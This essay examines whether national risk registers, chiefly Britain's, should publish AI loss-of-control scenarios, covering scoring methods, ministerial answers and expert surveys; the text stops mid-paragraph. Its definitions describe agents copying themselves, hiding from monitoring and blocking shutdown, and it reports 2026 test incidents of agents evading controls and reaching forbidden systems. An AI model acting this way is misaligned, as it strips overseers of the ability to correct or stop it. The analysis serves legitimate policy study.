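# Should national risk registers publish AI loss-of-control scenarios?

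## How national risk registers work and what loss of control means

A national risk register is a public list of the serious emergencies that a government thinks its country should prepare for. A typical entry describes one emergency, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, and gives an estimate of how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have added a new candidate for these lists, loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Whether governments should publish such scenarios depends partly on what a register is for and how officials make one. Britain has documented its practice at length.

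The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July 2026, is for people who plan for emergencies as part of their work, including those in businesses and in voluntary and community organisations. Households get advice from a separate government website, Prepare. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), written for newcomers, gives the total as 95 risks and shows how local planners adapt the national list. In England, 38 Local Resilience Forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health providers, write Community Risk Registers for their own areas. For instance, planners in Cumbria look at fuel deliveries to rural communities, while those in London look at the safety of high-rise homes.

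The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates emergency planning across government, described the register in *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) as a planning tool for professionals and not a prediction of future events. The 2026 edition, for example, includes a nuclear miscalculation between other countries to give hospitals, ports and power companies some idea of what they might have to cope with. Much of the work is the same whatever the cause, and the government keeps stockpiles and expert response teams for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services.

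### From classified assessment to public text

The public register is based on a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), in which the government assesses the most serious risks to the country and its overseas interests. The Cabinet Office described the process in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Officials first consult experts inside and outside government about which risks to include. Each risk then goes to the "lead government department" that handles the subject day to day, which owns and assesses it. For the 2023 edition of the register, the Cabinet Office required a risk to have a substantial national effect on safety, security or critical systems.

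The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Older NSRA instructions, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released among its evidence, required departments to make the scenario "challenging yet plausible" and to base it on sources such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. According to the instructions, every risk needs such a scenario because, without a common standard, officials could compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, making the ranking meaningless.

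A scenario also determines what people prepare for, so a poorly chosen one can misdirect them. Before Covid-19, British planners had based their reasonable worst-case scenario for a pandemic on influenza. Pandemics were already on the register, but the scenario was too narrow. The Cabinet Office now reports that it has widened its approach to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. The same risk applies to scenarios for dangers with little history, and is probably greater.

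The department then scores likelihood by estimating the percentage chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario will happen at least once within a set period, as the Cabinet Office explained in *Risk assessments*, part of the online 2023 edition. The figure for flooding is therefore the chance of the very bad flood in the scenario, which is much lower than the chance of any flood. The period is five years for non-malicious risks and two years for malicious ones such as cyber attacks, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

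Two risks in the same band may differ a good deal in their yearly likelihood, because the band can cover two years for one and five for the other. The table converts the official bands into rough yearly chances, assuming for simplicity that the danger stays constant from year to year.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the assessment period | Yearly chance if malicious (two-year period) | Yearly chance if non-malicious (five-year period) |
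|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | over 13% | over 5.6% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5–13% | 1–5.6% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.04–0.2% |
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.04% |

The scale is coarse because each boundary is five times the one below it. Two experts' estimates can differ by a factor of three and still fall in the same band. The bottom band extends down to zero, so it includes both one-in-a-thousand and one-in-a-million risks.

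Impact scores also run from 1 to 5, labelled minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Departments consider seven kinds of consequence: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The most severe consequences mainly determine the overall score. Catastrophic is the highest level, and a nationwide power cut already reaches it.

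Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then review the scores. According to the UK government's guide, the panels include people from industry, local bodies, charities and universities as well as government specialists, partly to avoid groupthink. Scores can change between editions. For 2026, officials raised the impact rating for a water infrastructure failure to catastrophic after further analysis indicated much greater effects on essential services than they had expected.

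Officials then plot the risk's likelihood and impact scores on a five-by-five grid, called the risk matrix, so that planners can quickly compare different kinds of danger. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen ("disease X") is near the top corner, with a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. This scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. A national power outage has the same impact but a lower likelihood.

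Finally, the government turns the NSRA into a register the public can read. It describes its approach as "transparent by default", but the register leaves out some highly sensitive areas, particularly around conflict, or gives them no entry of their own. Publication can also lag behind the assessment. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the 2023 edition drew on an NSRA completed in 2022. The government now says that it assesses risks continuously and updates the register "at appropriate intervals". Updates can also remove entries, as when the 2026 edition dropped the disruption of Russian gas supplies because Britain had come to rely on them less.

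### A 2026 entry, field by field

The UK government added seven risks to its National Risk Register in 2026, including a cyber attack on data infrastructure. *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, in Infosecurity Magazine, summarises the entry on that attack.

The scenario is a "disruptive and sophisticated" attack on one or more British colocation data centres, where many organisations house their servers in the same building. The attackers steal data, which may include customer information, intellectual property and details of how the victims operate. According to the entry, getting systems running again could take several days to weeks, and restoring the information could take years. The magazine puts the likelihood at 5–25% over two years, the period used for malicious risks, and rates the impact as moderate, with up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and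 costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

Those scores match the official matrix, where the government's guide plots cyber attacks as a group, under the number 11, with a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. But individual attacks in the group may score differently. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry for electricity infrastructure carried a note that its place on the matrix represented the average of several cyber scenarios. Infosecurity Magazine reports identical scores for the new attacks on water companies and on police systems, as one would expect if the government still averages in this way. The safest reading is that 5–25% describes cyber attacks as a group and may not be anyone's estimate for data centres in particular. The casualty figures are round upper limits, and they look more like the definition of "moderate" than a forecast of what this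 attack would do.

Verbal labels can also mislead readers who don't see the numbers. The magazine calls 5–25% "highly unlikely", while the government's guide labels the same band "High" when it discusses disease X.

The government separately scores a non-malicious counterpart to this entry, a national disruption to data infrastructure, among accidents and systems failures. On the matrix, the disruption is in the same likelihood band but one step higher for impact. British officials will thus give one kind of damage two entries when the causes differ enough. They also accept wide uncertainty. For another addition, a large digital outage, the magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to above 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic.

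The data-centre scenario is not very detailed. As summarised, it identifies a type of building, a type of loss and a recovery time, but no particular site or software flaw.

### Acute and chronic risks

Every risk on the matrix is acute, meaning a distinct, time-limited event that calls for an emergency response. The government's examples are fires, floods and terrorist attacks. Chronic risks wear down the economy, security or ways of life over many years, and the government's examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence".

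Acute and chronic risks need separate treatment because of how likelihood is scored. Assessors estimate the chance that a scenario will happen at least once in two or five years. This makes sense for a dam failure but makes little sense for the slow spread of drug-resistant bacteria, which is already under way and doesn't happen at a single moment. In July 2025 the UK government therefore published a companion document, the *Chronic risks analysis*, its first assessment designed specifically for medium- and long-term risks. It covers 26 risks under seven themes, one of which is technology and cybersecurity.

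Officials acknowledge that the separation between chronic and acute risks is not strict. Whenever departments update the NSRA and the register, they must show how chronic risks, including AI, appear in acute events and make them worse. The 2026 guide gives the example of cyber attacks, where AI can automate an attack, speed it up and lower the skill an attacker needs. In that example AI worsens an emergency that people cause, whereas in a loss-of-control emergency the AI system's own behaviour would be the problem.

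### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control begins when an AI system no longer acts under anyone's direction and the people responsible for it have no quick way to put that right. An event must meet both conditions. If a company's AI system gives customers wrong advice about refunds, but staff can correct it the same afternoon, the error is not loss of control. If a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, that is misuse, which may be very harmful, but the model is still doing what somebody told it to do.

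Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, the system's behaviour defeats attempts to oversee it. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, might copy itself to servers its operator does not own, hide its activity from monitoring software or block a command to shut down. This would not require malice or consciousness, since an agent with an ordinary goal might avoid being switched off because it could not then finish its task.

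In passive loss of control, people lose control of AI systems even though the systems don't resist them. This can happen when people hand over decisions until there are too many to check, or they are made too quickly or too obscurely, or when an organisation lets go of the staff who knew how to do the work by hand. For example, if an AI system manages all of a bank's payments, the bank can still switch it off, but only by stopping the payments. After a few years, the bank may have nobody left who could run them another way.

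Loss-of-control incidents vary in severity as well as form. In a mild case, an agent exceeds its permissions inside one firm's network, and engineers notice within hours, cut its access and repair the damage. This meets the definition for those hours but would fall well short of the register's national threshold. In a more serious case, agents might spread through the systems of many organisations and interrupt essential services, and regaining control might take weeks and require government help. The effects would resemble those of a major cyber attack, but there might be no attacker to arrest, deter or negotiate with. The most severe case is a permanent loss of control, in which people never regain the ability to correct or stop the systems, or could do so only through sacrifices that no society would accept.

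These degrees differ in how far the systems reach, how long control is absent and how hard it is to regain. The word "readily" in the definition covers all three, so two people can agree that control has been lost while describing events of very different sizes. A published entry would have to specify which degree it covers.

These distinctions do not fit neatly into the British categories. A widespread active loss of control looks like an acute risk, since it would start at an identifiable time and require a response. Passive loss of control looks chronic, at least until a breakdown shows how dependent people have become. A permanent loss fits neither category well, because emergency planners assume there will be a recovery. The assessment period is also debatable. An agent that escaped control by accident would presumably count as a non-malicious risk, assessed over five years, but if someone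 released it on purpose, the two-year period for malicious risks would seem to apply.

### Two decisions about publication

Governments can assess loss of control privately, so the dispute over registers is about how much of that work belongs in a public list. In Britain, the national register treats AI as a chronic risk, while a separate, unpublished AI Risk Register includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to a ministerial answer of February 2026 reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

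One decision is whether to list the risk at all. In the British system, an entry on the matrix means that a department has accepted ownership of the risk, written a scenario and given it scores that outsiders can question. Researchers disagree about whether loss of control can be scored defensibly. A government that doubts it can be might prefer to discuss the danger only as a chronic risk, or only as a possible cause of cyber attacks and power cuts.

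The other decision is how much of the scenario to publish. A government could publish only a title, or it could add the scores, the expected consequences for hospitals, banks and power companies, or the assumptions behind the estimate. It could even include the sequence of events by which the systems escape control and the weaknesses in the defences against them. British officials have already divided information this way for a home defence exercise called Operation ALBISTON SHADOW. They have announced that it will take place in 2027 and test the response to hybrid attacks, but they are keeping the precise scenario classified. In an entry on loss of control, a government could likewise tell a hospital how many days its systems might be down without describing how an AI agent got into them.

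## What governments have made public about loss of control

The British government has promised to publish its AI Risk Register, an official list of AI risks that now includes its loss-of-control scenarios. Ministers confirmed the promise in February 2024 but do not appear to have published any of the register since. Over the same period, British officials warned about loss of control in letters, speeches and parliamentary answers, but the government has kept its assessment of the danger secret.

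### The promise to publish the AI Risk Register

In a 2023 white paper, the British government proposed a central team to monitor AI risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, welcomed that plan in its response to the 2023 National Risk Register, but objected that the register did not include AI among its acute risks. As examples of sudden harm, the think tank said that AI could worsen accidents, cyber attacks and the spread of false information. These are all existing dangers that AI might aggravate, and the government still describes AI in much the same way in its 2026 documents.

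The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023. This team brought together policymakers and AI experts, and one of its main jobs was to maintain the AI Risk Register.

On 6 February 2024 the government published its response to the consultation on the white paper. Two days later an MP asked whether it would publish the risks on the new register. Saqib Bhatti, then a minister at DSIT, replied on 19 February that the government had "committed to engaging and publishing the risk register". According to Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces ministers' written answers, Bhatti also promised a call for evidence on the listed risks from spring 2024 but gave no date for publishing the register.

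When asked in a follow-up question how many risks it had identified and how many it had put on the register, DSIT gave no number. It repeated the commitment to publish and added that this would "commence from Spring 2024". Spring had previously been the date for the call for evidence, so either DSIT was now applying it to publication, or perhaps officials regarded the call for evidence as the first stage of publishing. Either way, outsiders had good reason to expect something that year.

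A new government took office after the general election in July 2024. When asked that September whether the government planned to introduce an AI risk register, the minister Feryal Clark replied that one already existed. According to Parallel Parliament, Clark said the register helped the government track risks and reduce their likelihood and impact, but did not mention publishing it.

In December 2024, a parliamentarian referred directly to the previous government's announcement and asked for a date. Lord Vallance, the minister who replied, said only that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public on our understanding of AI risks", according to Parallel Parliament. This was much weaker than the original commitment. Engaging the public could mean a consultation, a summary or a few speeches, and the reply did not commit the government to any of them.

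Neither minister said the government had dropped the promise, and neither explained the delay. Officials may have worried about security or public alarm, or the new government may have had other priorities. The ministers' answers don't show which explanation is right, so the episode is poor evidence that anyone judged publication dangerous.

In February 2026, Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered a question about whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. He neither agreed nor refused to include them. He said that officials kept all the register's risks under review so that it contained the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning, and that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk. In the same answer, also on Parallel Parliament, he confirmed that the AI Risk Register includes loss-of-control scenarios. That register's scope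 also appears to have widened, since ministers in 2024 described it as covering national security, the economy and society, and Jarvis added defence.

The answers from 2024 and 2026 suggest that the government has already scored loss of control in private. Bhatti described a register that "outlines" the likelihood and impact of each risk, and Jarvis placed loss-of-control scenarios on it. Officials may have changed the format since 2024 or left some scenarios without scores. But if the format is the same, ministers are deciding whether to release an assessment they already have, which would be much less work than producing one.

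### Who owns the register now

The UK government abolished DSIT in 2026. According to its official page on the former ministry, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, it divided DSIT's work between the Cabinet Office, the culture department and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The page does not mention the AI Risk Register.

The Cabinet Office is the most likely new home for the team that tracks AI risks across government, since related work is reportedly moving there. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported on 21 July 2026 that the Cabinet Office was taking over AI policy and the government's dealings with the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI models (*UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*).

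Other arrangements make the picture less clear. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, works in both the Cabinet Office and the new business department, according to the address on a September letter in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The government has also created an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, who gave the noncommittal answer of December 2024. Ministers placed it in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. They asked it to boost growth, strengthen public services and create opportunities with AI, which is a different job from maintaining a list of dangers.

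The Government Digital Service's undated *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a central log of their AI risks and share it with DSIT's risk team. DSIT has closed, so this guidance may be out of date.

If the Cabinet Office does now have the AI Risk Register, it is responsible for both the private list that includes loss of control and the public register that could include it. In February 2026, when a Cabinet Office minister was asked about an entry in the department's own register, the minister had to describe another department's document. Having both registers in one department would make it easier for officials to turn a scenario from the private list into an entry on the public one, but would not by itself give them a reason to do so.

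### AI in the 2026 register

Five months after Jarvis's answer, the government published the 2026 National Risk Register. Its press release counts seven new risks and names several of them, and the accompanying guide names others. Between them the two documents describe eight additions:

- interference in British democracy
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
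- a cyber attack on police systems
- an accidental or other non-malicious disruption to data infrastructure
- a "digital resilience failure"
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

The difference between seven and eight may come from how officials count linked scenarios, since the total of 95 consists of 87 standalone risks and eight linked ones. The named additions already exceed the official figure, and none of them is loss of control. Since the 2025 edition treated AI as a chronic risk, the 2026 edition probably has no separate loss-of-control entry.

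AI nevertheless had some influence on the new edition. The Cabinet Office's press release linked the new cyber entries to the rapidly growing sophistication and spread of AI. Darren Jones, the minister who presented the register to Parliament, gave the example of criminals using AI for cyber attacks. In the guide, the UK government says it continues to monitor how current and emerging AI capabilities affect the other risks on the list. Officials thus treat AI mainly as something that changes the likelihood or severity of emergencies with other causes.

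The entry closest to loss of control is probably the one on digital resilience failure. Officials based it on the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The damage was unintended and spread quickly because so many organisations depended on the same product. An AI system acting outside its instructions could also cause disruption on a similar scale without an attacker. Unlike a faulty update, though, an AI agent might keep acting while engineers work on the problem and interfere with the repair.

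A missing entry in the public register does not prove that the classified assessment lacks one. The government keeps some sensitive risks out of the public version. It may have assessed loss of control in the classified version and judged it unsuitable for publication, or too unlikely or too minor to qualify. It may also have decided that the chronic category was enough. Jarvis mentioned loss-of-control scenarios only in connection with the AI Risk Register, which is fairly weak evidence that the National Security Risk Assessment did not contain one in early 2026. Readers of the public register cannot tell which explanation is right, and in each case local emergency planners have no scenario to plan from.

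### The AI chapter of the Chronic Risks Analysis

Jarvis also pointed to the Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025. Its four-page chapter on AI does not mention loss of control, although the chapter's stated focus is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

The UK government's chapter concentrates instead on harms from how people build and use AI. Biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, and attackers can insert harmful data to distort a system's results. Criminals can use AI to commit fraud, carry out cyber attacks and produce child sexual abuse material. Automation may put people out of work and reduce income tax revenue. The chapter also covers privacy, copyright, energy use and the concentration of power in a few technology companies.

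Its forecasts follow the same pattern. In the short term, officials expect AI-enabled disinformation to increase mistrust and openly available models to help less skilled attackers. Over the longer term, they are unsure how many jobs AI will displace and warn that an arms race between countries could make it harder for them to agree on how to manage misuse.

The chapter comes closest to loss of control in its opening definition, where officials list rapid advances "outpacing safety measures" among the challenges. They report that the computing power used to train AI models was doubling every three to four months, but they do not describe what might happen if those measures failed.

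A diagram at the end connects AI to seven other risks. Two are acute risks in which people use AI to cause harm: a cyber attack, and an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The diagram could easily also have connected AI to a failure of digital services or electricity caused by the AI system's own behaviour.

That omission could affect other government work. A department updating its acute risks must consider the chronic ones. If it follows the AI chapter, it will consider whether AI helps a hacker or a terrorist, but nothing in the chapter would prompt it to consider an AI system that nobody is directing. The rule meant to connect chronic and acute risks therefore works poorly for loss of control, at least until the government revises the chapter. The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament.

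Neither this chapter nor the others give likelihood or impact scores. Officials used literature reviews, workshops about possible futures and maps of how risks affect one another, rather than probability estimates. They also suggest an exercise in which organisations combine several chronic risks into their own scenario. In the worked example, AI-designed ransomware increases the number of cyber attacks while a skills shortage leaves firms unable to hire enough defenders. A company could use the same exercise to consider loss of control, but it would have to think of that risk itself.

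The document also lists one risk without publishing the analysis. Its chronic risks include the use of end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone except the sender and recipient from reading a message. It has no chapter on encryption because, according to a note, the government is still reviewing its analysis of the effects on national security and public safety. Officials could list loss of control in the same way, although a title alone would give planners very little to work with.

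### Public warnings and the Manchester Compact

British officials have been more direct about loss of control outside their planning documents. The House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI* records a January 2026 exchange in which a peer quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about future autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. The peer also quoted the AI Security Institute, a government body, which had warned that the worst case could be "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

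Ministers have used milder language. In December 2025 Narayan said that many experts take the possibility of loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention", according to Parallel Parliament. In February 2026 the government was asked how it coordinated its preparations for such scenarios across departments. Narayan's reply in March, also on Parallel Parliament, again mentioned the experts' concern and described the AI Security Institute's research. The House of Lords Library concludes that both the current and previous governments have acknowledged the risk.

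Official language became sharper after several AI agents acted beyond their operators' intentions in summer 2026. That September, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan to ask what rules required companies to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. On 29 November, the leaders of the AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that developers have no known way to make a model consistently act as they intend, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe.

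Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter the next day, and announced a proposal for international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact". Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and intends to put the compact at the top of its agenda. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
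- Governments and the public are told about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The guardrail on disclosure is the closest the government has come to renewing the promise of 2024. It gives developers a clear duty to share what they know and report incidents, but is much vaguer about what governments must do. The announcement includes governments among those who should be told about the risks, but does not specify who should inform the public or in how much detail. It does not mention the AI Risk Register or the National Risk Register.

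A government could accept the guardrail and still keep its own assessment private, for example by requiring companies to publish theirs instead. But it would be awkward for Britain to ask other countries to support public disclosure while withholding a list it had promised to release. The compact is still a proposal. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may show whether governments will have any duty to disclose.

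British law also does not settle whether the government must publish the AI Risk Register, so the decision seems to rest with ministers. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that the government has not introduced the binding rules for the most powerful models that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto. A 2026 act gave ministers some powers to regulate AI safety, particularly over illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used these powers by October.

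The Prime Minister, MI5 and the AI Security Institute have already made the government's concern public, which weakens the possible objection that a register entry would reveal it. Their statements are mostly about whether developers can control their models, and whether they will still be able to as the models improve. A hospital or water company would need to know other things, such as which services might fail, for how long, and how likely the government thinks this is.

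### Documents from other countries

Several other countries publish national risk assessments with detailed scenarios, as Britain does. In *Analyses of Crisis Scenarios* (2019), the Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection described emergencies in detail and estimated their likelihood and consequences. Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection did the same for 44 hazards in its 2020 national risk analysis. Neither assessment included an AI loss-of-control scenario. Both came out before rapid advances in AI made loss of control a common subject in government, so they are a poor guide to what Norway or Switzerland would publish today.

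The United States has an official assessment that covers the most extreme form of loss of control. A 2022 law required the government to assess risks that could seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide, and the research organisation RAND did this for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examines AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and very large volcanic eruptions. It includes the possibility that AI could lead to "human disempowerment", which overlaps with a permanent loss of control.

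RAND could use physical evidence to estimate how often large asteroids strike, but it had no comparable record for AI and did not give disempowerment a numerical likelihood. The assessment's threshold, global catastrophe, is also higher than a national register's. A loss-of-control event that closed hospitals across one country for a week would be a national emergency but would fall far below that threshold. The assessment is therefore more useful to a government deciding which long-term dangers to study than to a local official writing an emergency plan.

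China's cybersecurity authorities published the first version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024. In it, they did not rule out that future AI systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a governing principle. The framework advises those who develop, provide and use AI on which dangers to guard against, but it does not set out a national emergency with a likelihood and an impact.

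The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four specified risks, alongside cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign the relevant chapter agree to assess these risks for each of their most advanced models and send the full reports to the EU's AI Office. A hospital manager would not learn from the code what to prepare for. California's disclosure law also places its main duties on developers.

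The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international agenda for AI safety research, helps set out the research that a sound public estimate of loss-of-control risk would need. It has one section on assessing that risk and another on controlling highly capable systems. It covers what scientists should work on, so it does not replace a government's judgement about its own country.

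The table compares these documents with the British ones.

| Document | Type | Public? | Names loss of control? | Loss-of-control scenario or score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register 2026 | National register | Yes | No separate entry | No |
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis 2025 | Long-term risk assessment | Yes | Not in the AI chapter | No |
| UK AI Risk Register | Internal government register | No | Yes, according to ministers | Scenarios, probably with scores |
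| Norway's crisis scenarios, 2019 | National risk assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Switzerland's risk analysis, 2020 | National risk assessment | Yes | No | No |
| RAND's US assessment, 2024 | Global risk assessment | Yes | Yes, as human disempowerment | Discussion without a numerical likelihood |
| China's framework 2.0, 2025 | Governance framework | Yes | Yes | No national scenario or score |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Code for AI companies | Yes | Yes | No; companies assess their own models |
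| Singapore Consensus 2026 | Research agenda | Yes | Yes | No; sets research priorities |

Most of the public documents that name loss of control are addressed to AI developers, researchers or national policymakers. The registers written for emergency planners leave it out. This is understandable, because developers are best placed to prevent loss of control and governments turned to them first. But hospitals, banks and power companies would have to deal with the consequences if prevention failed, and the British government has not released the one document in the table that seems to contain what they would need.

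## Whether loss of control can be scored like other risks

Likelihood would be the hardest part of a loss-of-control entry to defend. For flooding, officials can start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened compared with how often it could have. No country has yet had a national emergency because AI systems escaped human control, so officials have no cases from which to estimate a rate. They also lack an expert consensus. In October 2026, Rough reported continuing disagreement about what the risks from AI are and how likely they are.

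The danger may also change faster than the register does. In a statement to Parliament on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) cited AI Security Institute tests showing that the length of cyber security tasks leading models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Most recent models were well ahead of that trend. At five months per doubling, the length would grow about fivefold in a year and double twelve times over the five years for which officials score non-malicious risks. The trend may not last that long, but anyone giving a single likelihood for the whole period must guess about systems that nobody has built yet.

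A weak estimate also gains authority when a government publishes it. On the matrix, a likelihood score of 3 looks the same whether it comes from decades of river measurements or from a short meeting of people with little evidence. Local planners could copy the score into their own registers, and a minister could quote it to justify spending money or refusing to. RAND's researchers gave no number for human disempowerment in their 2024 assessment for the US government, and British officials could reasonably argue for doing the same.

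### Risks with little precedent

The register already includes other risks with little historical precedent. The 2026 edition lists disease X, a pathogen that nobody has identified, and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, a disaster that has never happened. The older NSRA instructions do not require a scenario to have a historical precedent.

These comparisons are of limited help. Epidemiologists assessing Disease X can look at how often new diseases have spread around the world. Nuclear miscalculation is a closer match to AI loss of control, because assessors have to reason from near misses and from what they know about weapons and procedures. But weapons and procedures change slowly compared with AI models.

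The register's wide probability bands make loss of control easier to score, because officials only have to decide whether the chance is closer to, for example, one in fifty or one in ten.

If officials leave loss of control out, a local planner with a small budget who reads a list of 95 risks will reasonably assume that the government considers it less urgent. That assumption would be wrong if officials left it out only because they could not agree on a number. A wrong score would also mislead people, perhaps more seriously, because they could quote it. The existing entries are a good argument against excluding every risk that lacks a base rate, but officials would still need enough evidence to put loss of control in one band rather than another.

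### The AI agent incidents of 2026

Some evidence now comes from real systems. Narayan's statement concerned several cases over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself reported these cases. In each one, people gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no further involvement. Agents got around technical controls, reached real-world systems they were not supposed to and found unintended ways to communicate with other agents. Some tried to get people to do things for them.

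All of this happened in testing or development environments, where researchers were probing or improving what the models could do. In some cases they had deliberately reduced the safeguards. The AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Some environments were set up wrongly, and some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and kept acting as if this were true after they reached the real internet. Narayan concluded that existing good security practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. But he also said that the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. Other organisations that meet the same standards may therefore be no better protected.

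To calculate a base rate from these cases, officials would first have to decide what to count. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents that involved different failures but shared a lack of monitoring. If he is right, each incident may be a single example of a different kind of event. Officials would also need to know how many times agents had worked under similar conditions without incident, which the ministerial statement does not say. Even with that figure, a rate from tests with weakened safeguards would probably overstate the risk per task in ordinary use. But ordinary use presumably involves far more tasks, so the total risk could still be substantial.

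Whether these incidents were losses of control is also debatable. The agents acted outside human direction, but people could still stop at least some of them. The AI Security Institute halted all the relevant activity once it detected its own incident. The cases look more like near misses. They make a loss-of-control scenario more plausible, because its first steps have now happened, but they provide little evidence of how often those steps would lead to a national emergency.

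### What experts estimate

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of the evidence, but it is little help in putting a number on the risk. Published in February 2026, it drew on guidance from more than 100 experts, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Based on a synthesis of research rather than a survey, it concludes that the "likelihood, nature, and timing" of loss of control "remain uncertain". Researchers lack detailed accounts of how loss of control might come about, and they do not know whether the worrying behaviour of today's models would grow into something worse. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes good test results less reassuring.

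Bengio and colleagues also wrote, several months before the summer's incidents, that current systems did not pose immediate loss-of-control risks. The incidents took place in tests, so they don't clearly prove the statement wrong, but an official relying on it now should check whether the writers still agree with it.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of national security practitioners conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The researchers sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. One question, as the researchers describe it, asked for the probability of AI "operating outside human control within ten years". The median answer was 33%. The middle half of the answers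 ranged from 15% to 75%, and answers tended towards the two ends of that range rather than the median.

Despite this disagreement, most respondents would have chosen similar scores on the British scale. If the yearly chance stays constant, a 33% chance over ten years is about 18% over five, and a 10% chance over ten years is just over 5% over five. The 87% of respondents who gave an answer of at least 10% would therefore put the event in one of the top two likelihood bands.

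It is unclear what event respondents had in mind, because the question, as described, sets no minimum level of harm. One person may have pictured an agent exceeding its permissions inside a laboratory, and another a permanent loss of control over AI in general. This might explain why the answers clustered at both ends. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, only 26% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Most put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%.

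The sample is a further weakness. The researchers recruited through professional networks and personal recommendations, which they acknowledge probably favoured people who already considered AI an important policy issue. All respondents were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on building superintelligent AI until scientists agree it can be done safely, supported the work. The timing also matters, because the survey closed six days before OpenAI published its account of its incident. The results are good evidence that people in this field take loss of control seriously, but much weaker evidence of how likely it is.

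*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a more careful method and a five-year period, matching the British one for non-malicious risks. The study, led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three rounds covering 24 kinds of AI risk. For the risks within their expertise, they judged how likely each of five levels of harm was between 2025 and 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

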